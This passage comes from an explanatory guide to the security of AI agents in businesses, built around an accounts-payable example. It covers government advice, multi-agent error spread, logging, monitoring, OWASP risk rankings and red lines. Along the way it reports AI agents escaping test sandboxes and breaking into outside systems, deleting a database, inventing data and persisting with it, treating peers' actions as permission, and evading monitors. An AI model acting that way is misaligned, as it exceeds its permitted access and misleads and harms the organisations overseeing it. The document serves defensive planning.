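ASD's advice after the incidents largely applies the joint guidance. Its September 2026 alert, *Risks of AI misalignment to Australian organisations*, offers mitigation advice and guidance on secure AI practices. The July notice on Hugging Face is more specific. It recommends isolating agents, controlling how they interact with other systems and having a way to interrupt them while they work. It also repeats the joint guidance's advice to start with lower-risk uses and extend autonomy in stages.

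In its August notice on the gym assistant, ASD advises people to review and approve an agent's actions, particularly those that may affect other users or outside services. Organisations with online services can be affected by their customers' agents even if they have deployed none themselves. ASD warns these organisations that agents might find and exploit flaws quickly and at scale, and recommends scanning software for vulnerabilities and authenticating users properly.

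On 12 November, ASD published guidance for organisations that test agents' hacking abilities or test agents for use in cyber defence. ASD's *Securing AI testing environments* concentrates on tests in which agents can run code, use credentials or reach networks, or in which testers have reduced the model's safeguards. It recommends that organisations:

- work out in advance how an agent could misuse its tools, permissions or network access;
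- limit permissions and use short-lived credentials that staff can quickly revoke;
- rehearse an emergency shutdown;
- fix vulnerabilities and apply the lessons of earlier incidents to later tests.

ASD also cautions against relying solely on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. Anthropic's cases support this warning, because the prompts included a statement that the models were offline, which nobody had checked. ASD's guidance does not cover agents in live use, and ASD refers readers to the joint guidance for those. A company trialling an accounts-payable agent is outside the main audience for ASD's guidance, but could still use its four recommendations.

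The UK's National Cyber Security Centre issued its interim advice in response to AISI's incident. According to the accountancy body ICAEW's *Cyber roundup* (2026), the centre recommends sandboxes with access controls, monitoring and careful prompting. It advises organisations to choose controls based on the agent's autonomy and how much risk they are willing to accept.

### Network limits for an office agent

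Experts disagree about how much of the problem better isolation can solve. Anthropic believes its four incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been offline as intended. But according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), researchers say better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. The Hugging Face incident supports their concern, because OpenAI had tested its sandbox and the agents still found flaws that nobody knew about. For most companies, though, the immediate problem is closer to Anthropic's, because an agent may have an open connection nobody has checked.

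OpenAI now requires high-risk code to run in virtual machines, with one set of network controls at the sandbox and an independent set in the surrounding infrastructure. If an agent defeats one set, the other should still block it. OpenAI is also isolating, restricting or replacing the supporting services that agents can reach, so that agents cannot use them to get around the controls.

An office agent usually needs far fewer connections than a research agent. The accounts-payable agent needs only its model, the mailbox, the contract repository and the finance system, so the company can block every other destination. The company should test the block by trying to reach a forbidden address from inside the sandbox, and repeat the test whenever the set-up changes. It should also check what the permitted systems can contact. If the contract repository automatically opened web links to create previews,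 for example, the agent might be able to reach the internet through it.

A network limit would not stop the agent from misusing the systems it is allowed to reach. For example, the agent could still extend every supplier's payment terms so that no invoice is overdue, because that needs access only to the finance system. To prevent this, the company would have to restrict which fields the agent can edit.

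## Why do agent failures spread, and why are they hard to trace?

Failures spread between AI agents because an agent usually accepts another agent's output, then acts on it with its own permissions. In experiments, one false statement has reached every agent in a team, and teams of agents have made riskier choices than single agents. Failures are hard to trace because each agent holds only part of the history, and the systems that agents change typically record only the final action. A company can trace many faults if it records who requested each action and what information the agent used. It can't rely on human review to stop faults in time, because agents act faster than people can check their work.

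### How one fault travels

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners illustrate structural risks with an example of a failure that no single bug fully explains. The system in their example has separate kinds of agent for planning a job, retrieving information and executing actions. A small flaw in the software that coordinates them makes the agents keep replanning and handing each other vague tasks. The extra messages and tool calls strain the system until parts of it fail. Agents then produce invented output, which other agents accept as true. One agent picks a malicious or misconfigured tool, whose instructions compromise another agent and expose sensitive data.

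A much smaller fault can cause a wrong payment. Suppose the company splits its accounts-payable work between a planning agent, a retrieval agent and an execution agent. A supplier called Harlow Print writes that it has changed banks and that the new account is in its renewed contract.

1. The planning agent asks the retrieval agent for the account number in the contract.
2. The retrieval agent opens the contract of another supplier, Harlow Paints, and replies that the contract confirms an account ending in 8841.
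3. The planning agent accepts the reply and tells the execution agent to enter the "confirmed" account in Harlow Print's record.
4. The execution agent edits the record and drafts a payment of £12,400.
5. An employee releases the payment, and the money goes to Harlow Paints.

The retrieval agent could only read contracts, but its mistake changed a supplier's record because the execution agent had permission to make the change. This is a confused deputy problem, although no attacker was involved. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, explain that agents are particularly susceptible to this problem because developers generally don't train models to question the authority behind an instruction. The mistake also became more convincing as it passed between agents, because the planning agent presented a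 misread document as a confirmed fact.

Something similar happened in AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several AI companies share files and a group chat. In mid-2025, OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people. A Claude model, asked to look it up, created an empty file with the list's name, and other agents treated the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days looking for the list, although people repeatedly told them it didn't exist.

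Agents can also treat other agents' behaviour as permission. During the Hugging Face attack, one agent cited its peers' actions as a reason to continue, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*.

### How far an error can spread

In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured how one false statement spreads through teams of agents built with six widely used software frameworks. They put a plausible but outdated notice about a data source into the first agent's standing instructions, then counted how many agents repeated it or relied on it. In five of the six frameworks, every agent eventually did, even in some teams where one agent's role was to review the others' work.

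In teams with a central manager, errors spread much further when they began with the manager. In the two frameworks tested, these errors reached all the agents, while errors that began with a worker reached only 10% or 16% of them. For the accounts-payable team, this suggests checking the planning agent's messages most carefully.

Repetition also helps an error spread. In the researchers' model, each agent that holds the error has a chance β of passing it to a given colleague in each round. If k agents repeat it independently, the chance that the colleague adopts it is:

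1 − (1 − β)^k

The researchers estimated that in teams where all the agents talk to each other, one agent would pass the error to another 37% of the time (β = 0.37), which implies that three agents together would do so 75% of the time. They estimated that an agent had at most a 2.5% chance of dropping the error in each round.

Later corrections meant undoing more work. When the researchers intervened at the second step of a conversation, the team had produced one round of work containing the error. By the sixth step, it had produced nearly four such rounds.

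These results probably overstate how far an ordinary mistake would spread, because agents are supposed to follow their standing instructions. When Xie and colleagues inserted a bare false claim as a normal message, it reached the final output in fewer than 12% of runs in most cases, but in 47% for one framework on one set of tasks. Claims that sounded official spread far more often, so a label such as "confirmed" is risky unless the system can show what confirmed it.

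The researchers also tested software that sits between the agents, splits each message into claims and compares them with claims it has already verified. It blocks claims that contradict these, and either checks new claims or marks them as uncertain. This kept the error out of the final result in at least 89% of runs.

A company can get some of the same benefit from the fixed-field forms described earlier, which Reid and colleagues recommend for messages between agents. If the retrieval agent had been required to supply the contract number and the supplier's name with the account, ordinary software could have compared the names and rejected the Harlow Paints contract.

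The agencies also suggest having redundant agents check each other's outputs. This gives less protection than it seems, because models often make the same mistakes. Reid and colleagues cite a study of more than 350 models in which, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Checking an account number against the contract is better than asking a second agent whether it looks right.

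### Why a team can be less careful than one agent

Agents in a team may also fail to deal with a problem because each keeps to its own part of the job. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, examined 12 tasks and found that teams behaved less ethically than single agents. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) then investigated why in *Aligning AI Teams*.

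In their main experiment, agents built software to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000. It couldn't do both, so the test measured how much safety the agents would sacrifice to meet the cost limit. The researchers compared a single agent with a team in which a manager divided the work among eight programmers. They used five Claude models and typically ran each arrangement about 30 times per model.

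| Model | Change in share of sepsis cases caught, team compared with single agent |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | −59 percentage points |
| Opus 4.7 | −36 |
| Opus 4.6 | −35 |
| Opus 4.1 | −5 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | −1 |

More capable models had the largest gaps here, but not elsewhere. When the agents built a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 points for the other models. A company therefore can't predict how a team of agents will behave from tests of a single agent, or from the same team's results on another task.

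Across the models, single agents caught 24 percentage points more sepsis cases than teams did. Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of this gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem for someone else. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished software, to discover that it missed patients and to fix it once they knew. When the researchers controlled for these three behaviours, the gap fell by 84%, to 4 points.

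The evidence for this explanation is good but not conclusive. In the recommender task, the three behaviours consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7. The AI model that labelled the behaviours had already been given each run's outcome, which could have influenced its labels, although it had to support them with quotations.

Group chats and mutual review did not reliably close the gap. Teams did better when the manager made one programmer responsible for the whole system's safety and let it change any file. Teams with this safety lead caught 26 points more sepsis cases than ordinary teams. Adding a written safety specification raised the gain to 32 points and made it more consistent across models.

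The company could similarly make one agent responsible for checking each payment from the supplier's email to the final draft. Letting that agent edit everything would conflict with least privilege, so the company might allow it only to put payments on hold. The experiment did not test a lead with such limited powers.

### Why ordinary logs fall short

The agencies illustrate accountability risks with a team of agents that approves payments or updates records. When something goes wrong, the cause is hard to trace because each agent made only part of the decision and the logs are fragmented.

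In the Harlow case, the finance system's log would record that the execution agent changed an account number, that it had permission to do so and that an employee released the payment. Every entry would look legitimate, and none would show that the instruction came from the planning agent or that the account number came from the wrong contract.

Delegation makes this worse, because agents can start sub-agents or pass tasks along chains that operators can't see. Even an account name may not identify the agent behind an action. In the UK test described earlier, AISI found that agents had used accounts that other agents had created in separate runs.

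Investigators often diagnose conventional software by repeating the request and reproducing the failure. This is less reliable with agents because the same request can lead to different actions. If the retrieval agent opens the right contract the second time, the company learns little about what went wrong the first time.

The agencies warn that recording agents' long chains of reasoning produces very large logs, often repetitive and loosely structured, in which useful information is hard to find. Researchers are developing AI tools to search these logs for the cause of a failure. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) defines the task as finding the earliest step whose error made the system fail. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that every method tested was markedly worse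 at finding the step than at finding the agent responsible. Some failures have no decisive step, because the harm comes from a combination of actions that were each reasonable.

### What a usable record contains

The agencies' logging advice is spread across several lists, but a company can meet much of it by recording six things for every tool call:

- **Requester:** the agent that asked for the action, and the person on whose behalf it was working.
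- **Input source:** the exact email, document or agent message that the action relied on.
- **Tool call:** the tool and the details the agent gave it.
- **Permission used:** the agent's identity and the specific right that allowed the action.
- **Approval:** who approved the action and what they saw, or the rule that made approval unnecessary.
- **Result:** what the tool returned or changed, including the old value.

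For the Harlow payment, the record might look like this:

| Requester | Input source | Tool call | Permission used | Approval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance manager, through planning agent | Harlow Print's email | Retrieval agent searches contracts for "Harlow" | Read contracts | Not required | Account ending 8841, from Harlow Paints' contract |
| Finance manager, through planning agent | Retrieval agent's message: "confirmed in contract" | Execution agent edits Harlow Print's record | Change supplier records | Not required | Account changed from 2290 to 8841 |
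| Finance manager, through planning agent | Harlow Print's invoice and supplier record | Execution agent drafts payment | Create payments | Not required | Draft for £12,400 to 8841 |
| Finance employee | Draft payment | Employee releases payment | Release payments | Employee saw supplier and amount, but not the account change | £12,400 paid to 8841 |

An investigator can work backwards from the payment. The draft used the account in Harlow Print's record. The execution agent had changed that account because of a message from the retrieval agent, which had relied on Harlow Paints' contract. The retrieval agent therefore made the original mistake.

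The record also shows that nobody had to approve the change of account and that the release screen didn't display it. Fixing these two weaknesses in the company's controls would help against many other errors and frauds, whereas fixing the contract search would prevent only similar mistakes. The company can also search the record for other actions that relied on the same contract or message.

This short record doesn't replace the full transcripts, which may explain why the agent chose the wrong contract. Turner reports in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* that the UK's NCSC recommends keeping transcripts alongside access and network logs from the sandbox, and making the logs impossible to alter where practical. The company should restrict access to the transcripts and logs, because they contain the same bank details and emails it is trying to protect.

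### Detecting a fault and stopping the agents

Simple rules can detect some faults before they cause a loss. Finance software could hold any payment to an account that already belongs to another supplier, which would have stopped the Harlow payment. For less predictable problems, the agencies recommend comparing agents' reports with system logs and automatically reducing an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly.

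AI monitors can read far more than people can, but they also miss things. Anthropic tested its monitoring ten times against 40 simulated attacks. Half the attacks went undetected in all ten tests, and only eight were caught every time, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). Anthropic designed these attacks for the test, so the results don't show how often a monitor would miss an ordinary payment error.

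Human review quickly becomes a bottleneck. An employee who takes two minutes to check an action can check 30 an hour, so a team of agents taking 600 actions an hour would need 20 reviewers. Reid and colleagues recommend setting a maximum workload for each reviewer and slowing or pausing agents when the queue exceeds it. They also suggest inserting known errors into the queue to measure how many the reviewers catch.

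When a company detects a serious fault, it must be able to stop more than one program, because stopping only the planning agent may leave its sub-agents running. The NCSC advises organisations to be able to "pull the plug" immediately, which may include cutting an agent's network access and its connection to the model. Reid and colleagues recommend that a shutdown signal pass automatically to every sub-agent, and that agents have time limits in case it fails.

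A company will hesitate to use an emergency stop if every false alarm halts the whole payment run, so some products offer smaller stops. Axios describes one from MuleSoft, a software company owned by Salesforce, that can halt a single request, a session, an agent or a customer's entire account. It also blocks the credentials the agent needs.

Even a prompt human response can be too slow. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI required its responders to pause suspicious activity unless they could identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database took nine seconds. OpenAI is working towards fully automatic shutdown for severe problems. For irreversible actions, companies need controls that work before the action happens.

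### Recovering from a failure

Rollback means returning a system to an earlier state that worked. The agencies recommend it for agents, and Reid and colleagues suggest saving checkpoints during long tasks. Rollback works well for files and database records, but it can't recall a released payment, a sent email or leaked data.

Restoring the whole finance system to last Tuesday would also erase every correct change since then. With a detailed record, the company can reverse just the changes that depended on the error. It must also correct the agents' memories and shared files, or an agent may find the old "confirmed" account and enter it again.

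The NCSC advises organisations to include agents in their normal incident response, much as they would include users. For the Harlow payment, the company could:

1. suspend the three agents' credentials and hold all unreleased drafts;
2. preserve the logs, transcripts and memories before anyone restarts the agents;
3. ask its bank and Harlow Paints to return the money, and tell Harlow Print that its payment will be late;
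4. find and correct every other record that relied on the same error;
5. restart the agents with less access until staff have fixed the controls and tested them.

Stopping the agents may take much less time than finding out what they did. AISI quickly shut the agents down, but then needed hours and days to review all the runs with automated scans and human experts. The NCSC suggests running early trials during office hours, when staff can intervene, and extending them to nights and weekends only after the controls have proved effective.

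## Can the risks be ranked?

An organisation can rank the risks of a particular agent by estimating how often each failure would happen and how much harm it would do. Ranking the risks of agents in general is harder, because the order depends on what an agent reads and what it can change. The most defensible general order is excess access, then prompt injection, then unintended behaviour. The joint guidance gives no order, and published rankings differ so much that one puts manipulation of an agent's goals first and another puts it last.

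### What the agencies say about priorities

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners call privilege risks "a key concern" and discuss them first, but they don't number their five categories. They also describe identity as "every bit as important as privilege". They treat prompt injection as a weakness that agents inherit from language models, and also mention it as one of several techniques for manipulating an agent. The agencies don't name it as the top threat to agents, although some commentary says they do.

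The agencies come closest to a ranking method in their advice on human approval. They recommend classifying each of an agent's actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility, and choosing safeguards to match. An organisation that follows this advice ranks specific actions rather than broad categories of risk. For the accounts-payable agent, changing a supplier's bank details would rank far above reading a contract, because the company might never recover a misdirected payment.

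### OWASP's rankings

OWASP publishes the best-known public rankings. One top ten covers applications that use a language model as a component, and another covers agents. OWASP has also ranked agents' risks by severity.

OWASP (2024) compiled the 2025 edition of its list of language-model risks from brainstorming, voting and feedback from practitioners. The edition that replaced it in August 2026 was the first to use incident data. Practitioners' votes counted for three-quarters of the ranking and incidents for one-quarter, according to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026). The security company ReversingLabs reports that the project collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms, then used software to sort the 6,639 that had enough detail. The project's leaders gave the vote more weight so that one unusual year of incidents would not override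 practitioners' judgement.

OWASP (2025) published its list for agents in December 2025 and credits it to more than 100 researchers, practitioners, user organisations and technology providers. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025), in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, describe an expert review board and thousands of comments, and give a real incident or a demonstrated attack for most of the entries. Neither account mentions a vote or a scoring formula. One example per entry can show that a risk is real but not that it is greater than the risk listed below it, so the numbering is weak evidence of how the risks rank.

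In March 2026, OWASP published version 0.8 of its AI Vulnerability Scoring System, which lists ten risks of agents "in descending order of expert-assessed severity". The table compares the four rankings, matching entries with similar content but different names.

| Risk | Language models, 2025 | Language models, 2026 | Agents, December 2025 | Agents by severity, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
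| Prompt injection or manipulated goals | 1 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Disclosure of sensitive information | 2 | 2 | Not listed | Not listed |
| Excessive agency, or misuse of tools and access | 6 | 3 | 2 and 3 | 1 and 2 |
| Compromised suppliers and components | 3 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Runaway use of computing resources | 10 | 6 | Not listed | Not listed |
| Misinformation | 9 | 7 | Not listed | Not listed |
| Failures that cascade between agents | Not listed | Not listed | 8 | 3 |
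| Agents that turn against their purpose | Not listed | Not listed | 10 | Not listed |

The two rankings for agents include mostly the same risks, and OWASP says its agentic top ten draws largely on the scoring system's categories. Their order probably differs because they use different criteria. A list of how attackers get in would start with injected instructions, since many attacks begin with one. But an injected instruction does damage only through a tool or a permission, so a list ordered by severity would put tools and permissions first.

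The scoring system also has a formula for individual flaws. It takes a flaw's score on CVSS, the standard scale from 0 to 10 for the severity of software flaws, and adds an uplift for the agent:

uplift = (10 − CVSS score) × (factor total ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

The factor total is the sum of the scores for ten features of the agent, such as acting without human sign-off and remembering earlier sessions. Each feature scores 0, 0.5 or 1. The threat multiplier depends on how well developed the known attacks are, and is normally 0.97. Suppose a flaw in the accounts-payable agent's mailbox tool has a CVSS score of 6, and the agent's factor total is 5. The uplift is (10 − 6) × (5 ÷ 10) × 0.97 = 1.94, and adding it to the CVSS score gives 7.9. If the company has strong safeguards, it multiplies this total by 0.67 and gets 5.3.

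Such scores help a security team decide which flaw to fix first. They don't estimate how many attacks a company will face or how much money it will lose. The strongest safeguards can lower a score by at most a third, although some reduce a company's losses by far more.

### Why incident counts mislead

Counting incidents may not be a more objective way to rank risks than asking experts to vote. On incidents alone, prompt injection would have dropped out of OWASP's 2026 top ten. OWASP's explanation, which Infosecurity Magazine quotes, is that "teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database". This is plausible, but the count would also be low if criminals rarely used the technique, and the incident data can't distinguish between these explanations.

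Misinformation had the widest gap in the other direction, ranking near the bottom among practitioners but near the top when ranked by incidents. Invicti suggests that practitioners are still thinking of chatbots, whose wrong answers a person can ignore. In its example, an agent reports a critical software flaw that doesn't exist, and an engineer spends three hours looking for it.

The main problem with public counts is selective disclosure. Researchers have good reason to publish the flaws they find in famous products, but a company that loses £12,000 to a redirected payment would often rather keep it quiet. Vulnerability databases also mainly record flaws in products, so they would miss cases where a company gave a sound product too much access.

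Incident counts are also hard to interpret without knowing exposure, which is how many agents were running and how much they did. Suppose a database holds 40 incidents involving coding agents and 5 involving payment agents. If companies run 100,000 coding agents and 1,000 payment agents, the incident rates per agent are 0.04% and 0.5%, so the rate for payment agents is more than 12 times as high. Nobody has reliable figures for exposure. According to VPN Central's *OWASP Releases Agentic AI Security Report With New Governance Guidance*, a June 2026 OWASP report found that the number of security advisories appears to depend on adoption and community activity as well as on agents' autonomy.

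Votes have their own biases, since practitioners know most about the problems they work on. A risk that ranks high in both votes and incidents therefore deserves more attention than one that ranks high in only one of them. In OWASP (2026), Michael Bargury, whose company Zenity supports the project, says that expert judgement and incidents agree most clearly on excessive agency. This agreement is useful but not independent confirmation, because Zenity sells security for agents and the practitioners who voted had probably read about some of the same incidents.

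### Estimating expected loss

A company can produce its own ranking by estimating what each risk would cost in an average month. For attacks that arrive in what an agent reads, the calculation is:

expected loss = inputs × share malicious × success rate × loss per success

Suppose the accounts-payable agent reads 10,000 emails a month, 1 in 1,000 contains an attack, and 2% of attacks succeed. These numbers are illustrative. The company would face 10 attacks a month and an average of 0.2 successes, or one every five months.

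Suppose also that the company pays no more than £50,000 to a recently changed account until an employee has phoned the supplier, and that every successful thief gets the full amount. The expected loss is then 0.2 × £50,000 = £10,000 a month. The company could reduce this by lowering the limit, buying a filter that stops 90% of attacks, or both.

| Controls | Successful attacks a month | Loss per success | Expected monthly loss |
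|---|---|---|---|
| £50,000 limit | 0.2 | £50,000 | £10,000 |
| £50,000 limit and filter | 0.02 | £50,000 | £1,000 |
| £500 limit | 0.2 | £500 | £100 |
| £500 limit and filter | 0.02 | £500 | £10 |

With these figures, the expected loss with the lower limit is a tenth of the expected loss with the filter. The lower limit is also more dependable, because attackers may adapt to the filter. If they did, and the filter stopped only half of their attacks, the expected loss with the filter and the higher limit would be £5,000.

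The lower limit saves £9,900 a month but leads to more phone calls. If a call takes 15 minutes of an employee's time at £30 an hour, it costs £7.50, so the limit is worth having unless it leads to more than 1,320 extra calls a month. That many suppliers are unlikely to change banks in a month. Late payments might add to the cost, but they would have to be very expensive to change the conclusion.

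A company rarely knows what share of its emails are malicious or how often attacks succeed. It can still compare the two controls, because these unknown figures change every row of the table by the same proportion. If attacks were ten times as common, all four losses would be ten times as large and their order would stay the same.

Some risks come from mistakes rather than attackers. For these, the company can replace the first three terms with the number of tasks and the share that go wrong.

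### What an average hides

The expected loss of £10,000 a month is an average, and most months would pass without any loss. If the attacks are independent, the chance that all ten fail in a month is 0.98^10, or about 82%, and the chance of three such months in a row is about 55%. A company could easily get through its first quarter without a loss and wrongly conclude that the higher limit was safe.

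The formula also leaves out whether a loss can be reversed. Suppose the agent prepares 1,000 payments a month and overpays honest suppliers in 2 of them, by an average of £3,000. The gross loss is £6,000, but if the suppliers return 90% of it, the net loss is £600 plus the time spent recovering the money. The same amount sent to a thief is likely to be harder to recover, because the thief will try to move it before anyone notices. The company should therefore count only the money it doesn't expect to recover, plus the cost of putting things right.

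An average also treats a steady small loss and a rare disaster as equal. A company might lose £10,000 every month through small errors, or it might have a 1 in 1,000 chance each month of losing £10 million. Both have an expected loss of £10,000 a month. But a company with £2 million in reserves could absorb the small errors for years, while a single disaster would bankrupt it. Over five years, the chance of at least one such disaster is:

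1 − 0.999^60 ≈ 0.058, or about 6%.

A company should therefore deal first with any loss it couldn't survive, even an unlikely one, and rank the rest by expected loss. It should also include harm to other people. If customers' medical records leak, the company's own costs may be much smaller than the damage to the customers, so counting only those costs would rank the risk too low.

### Are the risks just links in one chain?

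Many of the risks lead to one another, so ranking them separately may not make sense. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* describes a chain in which a hijacked goal leads to tool misuse, then to cascading failures and then to people trusting the agent too much. The scoring system comes with a warning that its most common risks "often overlap or reinforce each other". The agencies' joint guidance also concludes that risks can interact unpredictably.

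*Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026) gives an example similar to the accounts-payable agent. An assistant says that a supplier payment is safe because it has checked the company's policy requirements, but a poisoned entry in its memory has influenced that check. A finance employee then approves the payment, which is fraudulent. One person could correctly blame the poisoned memory, and another the employee's misplaced trust.

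The objection is correct that blame can't be divided between injection and excess access. In the payment example, stopping every injection would save £10,000 a month, and lowering the limit to £500 would save £9,900. Those savings add up to £19,900, nearly twice the original loss, so they can't be separate parts of it.

A company can still compare the effects of strengthening each link. Lowering the payment limit removes 99% of the loss, while the injection filter removes 90%. Some links also belong to several chains. A payment limit reduces the harm from an injected instruction, a misread invoice and a stolen credential, but an injection filter helps only with the first. The company can therefore define its top risk as the one where a given amount of effort would prevent the most harm across all the chains that include it.

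This approach assumes that changing one link doesn't affect the others, which is only roughly true. With a £500 limit, a thief would need 100 successful attacks to steal £50,000. Some thieves would give up, and others would send many more emails, which would raise the number of attacks but also make them easier to notice.

For interactions like this, the agencies recommend System-Theoretic Process Analysis, a method from safety engineering. It starts with the losses an organisation wants to avoid and works backwards to the combinations of actions and missing controls that could cause them. The analysis takes more time than a ranking, so a company might reserve it for agents that could cause a loss it couldn't survive.

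### How the order changes between deployments

Suppose three organisations each deploy one agent. The first uses a research assistant that searches the web and reads the company's shared files, but has no tools for changing anything. The second uses the accounts-payable agent. The third uses a coding agent that installs software components and holds a credential for changing the company's live systems.

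The table ranks five risks for each, based on how much harm the organisation could still prevent. "Compromised components" means software that does harm without having to deceive the model.

| Risk | Research assistant | Accounts-payable agent | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excess access | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Unintended behaviour, including mistakes | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Compromised components | 4 | 4 | 3 |
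| Failures that spread or leave no trace | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Excess access ranks only third for the research assistant because the company has already removed the tools that could do the most damage. Prompt injection ranks first because the assistant reads both confidential files and web pages that anyone could have written. An instruction hidden in a page could make the assistant send confidential text out in a web request. If the company restricted the assistant to public material, there would be little confidential text to leak, and wrong answers would become the main problem.

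Ranking prompt injection first also assumes that the assistant can actually only read. The OpenAI agent that got into the Medicare website was doing research too, so the organisation should enforce the read-only limit in the systems the assistant can reach.

For the accounts-payable agent, excess access comes first because the company can still reduce that risk a lot at little cost, for example with the lower payment limit. Prompt injection is a close second because criminals have an obvious reason to attack an agent that handles payments, and the agent has to read outsiders' emails to do its job. Mistakes come third because honest suppliers usually return money sent to them by mistake. In the illustrative figures, mistakes cost £600 a month and attacks cost £10,000.

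For the coding agent, mistakes overtake prompt injection. Suppose it carries out 2,000 tasks a month and 1 in 10,000 ends in a destructive mistake that costs £200,000:

2,000 × 0.0001 × £200,000 = £40,000 a month.

Suppose it also reads 20,000 pages and files from outside the company, 1 in 100,000 is malicious, and 5% of those attacks succeed and cause the same damage:

20,000 × 0.00001 × 0.05 × £200,000 = £2,000 a month.

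These figures are also invented, but mistakes would still rank above injection unless the figures understated the relative risk of injection by a factor of 20. Mistakes rank higher because any task can go wrong, while only a few inputs come from an attacker. Injection might well rank second for an agent that often worked on code submitted by strangers, because such an agent would face many more malicious inputs.

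Excess access still ranks first for the coding agent, because a narrower credential would reduce the damage from attacks and from mistakes like the one at PocketOS. Compromised components rise to third because the agent installs other people's software as part of its work, and a malicious component may be able to use whatever access the agent has.

Failures that spread rank last in all three cases only because each organisation runs a single agent. If the accounts-payable company split the work between several agents, as in the Harlow example, this risk could rise to third.

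### An overall order

An organisation that knows little about its future agents beyond their ability to take actions could start with the ranking below. High confidence means that better evidence would probably not change the risk's rank. Low confidence means that a move of one or two places would not be surprising.

| Place | Risk | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Excess access | Fairly high |
| 2 | Prompt injection | Moderate |
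| 3 | Unintended behaviour | Moderate to low |
| 4 | Compromised components | Low |
| 5 | Failures that spread or leave no trace | Low |

**Excess access** comes first because it increases the damage from every other risk on the list. The agencies write that an agent's privileges "directly determine the level of risk" it can introduce. OWASP's severity ranking puts tool misuse and access control violations in the top two, and the votes and incidents behind its 2026 language-model list both support ranking excess access high. An organisation can also reduce access without waiting for better models.

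Larry Maccherone, founder of the software company Lumenize, disagrees. He told ReversingLabs that "the cure for excessive agency is more agency". He argues that a system needs freedom to find and repair its own weaknesses, and that better feedback will protect it more than additional approval steps. This may be a good argument for some software that maintains itself, but it is much weaker for an agent that pays suppliers, because the feedback arrives after the money has gone.

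**Prompt injection** ranks second because nobody can fully prevent it and many useful agents have to read untrusted input. Practitioners have put it first in all three editions of OWASP's language-model list. Confidence in this placement is only moderate because the public record contains few incidents and the severity ranking puts manipulated goals last. Agents that read only material the organisation controls are much less exposed.

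**Unintended behaviour** could move up from third to second. OWASP ranked rogue agents tenth in December 2025, but that ranking may be out of date because OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents have since broken into other organisations' systems. The risk also grows as agents take on more work, even if no attacker targets them. The main reason to keep it third is that most of the serious incidents happened in hacking tests, not in ordinary office work.

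**Compromised components** rank fourth in both of OWASP's current top-ten lists, but eighth in its severity ranking. Expected loss may understate this risk, because one compromised supplier can affect hundreds of customers at once, as the theft of Drift's tokens did. A company that depends heavily on one supplier's agent could reasonably rank this risk higher.

**Failures that spread or leave no trace** are the hardest to rank. OWASP ranks cascading failures third by severity but eighth in its agentic top ten, and most of the evidence on them comes from experiments. Poor records rarely cause a loss by themselves, but they can let one continue for longer. Where these failures should rank depends mainly on how many agents an organisation connects and how much those agents rely on one another's output.

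## Where should an organisation draw red lines?

An organisation should draw red lines around actions that it couldn't undo or that would cause unacceptable harm, and around an AI agent's power to change its own limits. A red line is a limit on access or actions that people set in advance and the agent cannot override. Software outside the model has to enforce it, because a model can misinterpret or fail to follow an instruction. Human approval works best when it covers only a few important actions. In one test, 1,053 people each saw a dangerous command among routine requests, and only 13.6% rejected it. It is less clear whether agents should do anything beyond low-risk tasks, and parts of the joint guidance support each answer.

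### Limits the agencies already recommend

In its interim advice of August 2026, the UK's NCSC tells organisations to document what an agent may and may not do, including any red lines it must not cross, Turner reports. The earlier joint guidance does not use the term "red line".

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners do recommend "do-not-do" rules and constraints that agents cannot override. Five of their recommendations come closest to red lines:

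- No agent should have broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems.
- No agent should be able to change its own privileges.
- No agent should have write access to logs.
- No agent should carry out a high-impact action without prior human approval.
- No agent should decide when approval is necessary. The system's designers or operators should decide that.

An organisation should apply the rules on privileges, logs and approval decisions to every agent, because the other limits depend on them. An agent that could change its own privileges could give itself the right to release payments. If it could decide when approval was necessary, it could treat a large payment as routine, and if it could edit the logs, the payment might go unnoticed.

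The rule on high-impact actions needs more work, because each organisation has to write its own list of them. The agencies give system resets, outgoing network connections and the deletion of critical records as examples of actions where an error would have serious consequences.

David C of the NCSC advises against using a language model where the remaining risk is intolerable. He suggests judging the impact of prompt injection by imagining that an attacker has direct access to the agent's tools. If the accounts-payable agent could release payments, a thief with its tools could empty the company's bank account, so the company should not give it that ability, however well the model performs in tests.

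The NCSC said in May 2026 that an agent is not ready for deployment if the organisation can't understand, monitor or contain what it does, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*.

### Three rules for combining capabilities

Capabilities that are safe separately can be dangerous together. An agent that reads strangers' emails may be harmless until someone also lets it edit bank details. Three published rules help organisations spot such combinations.

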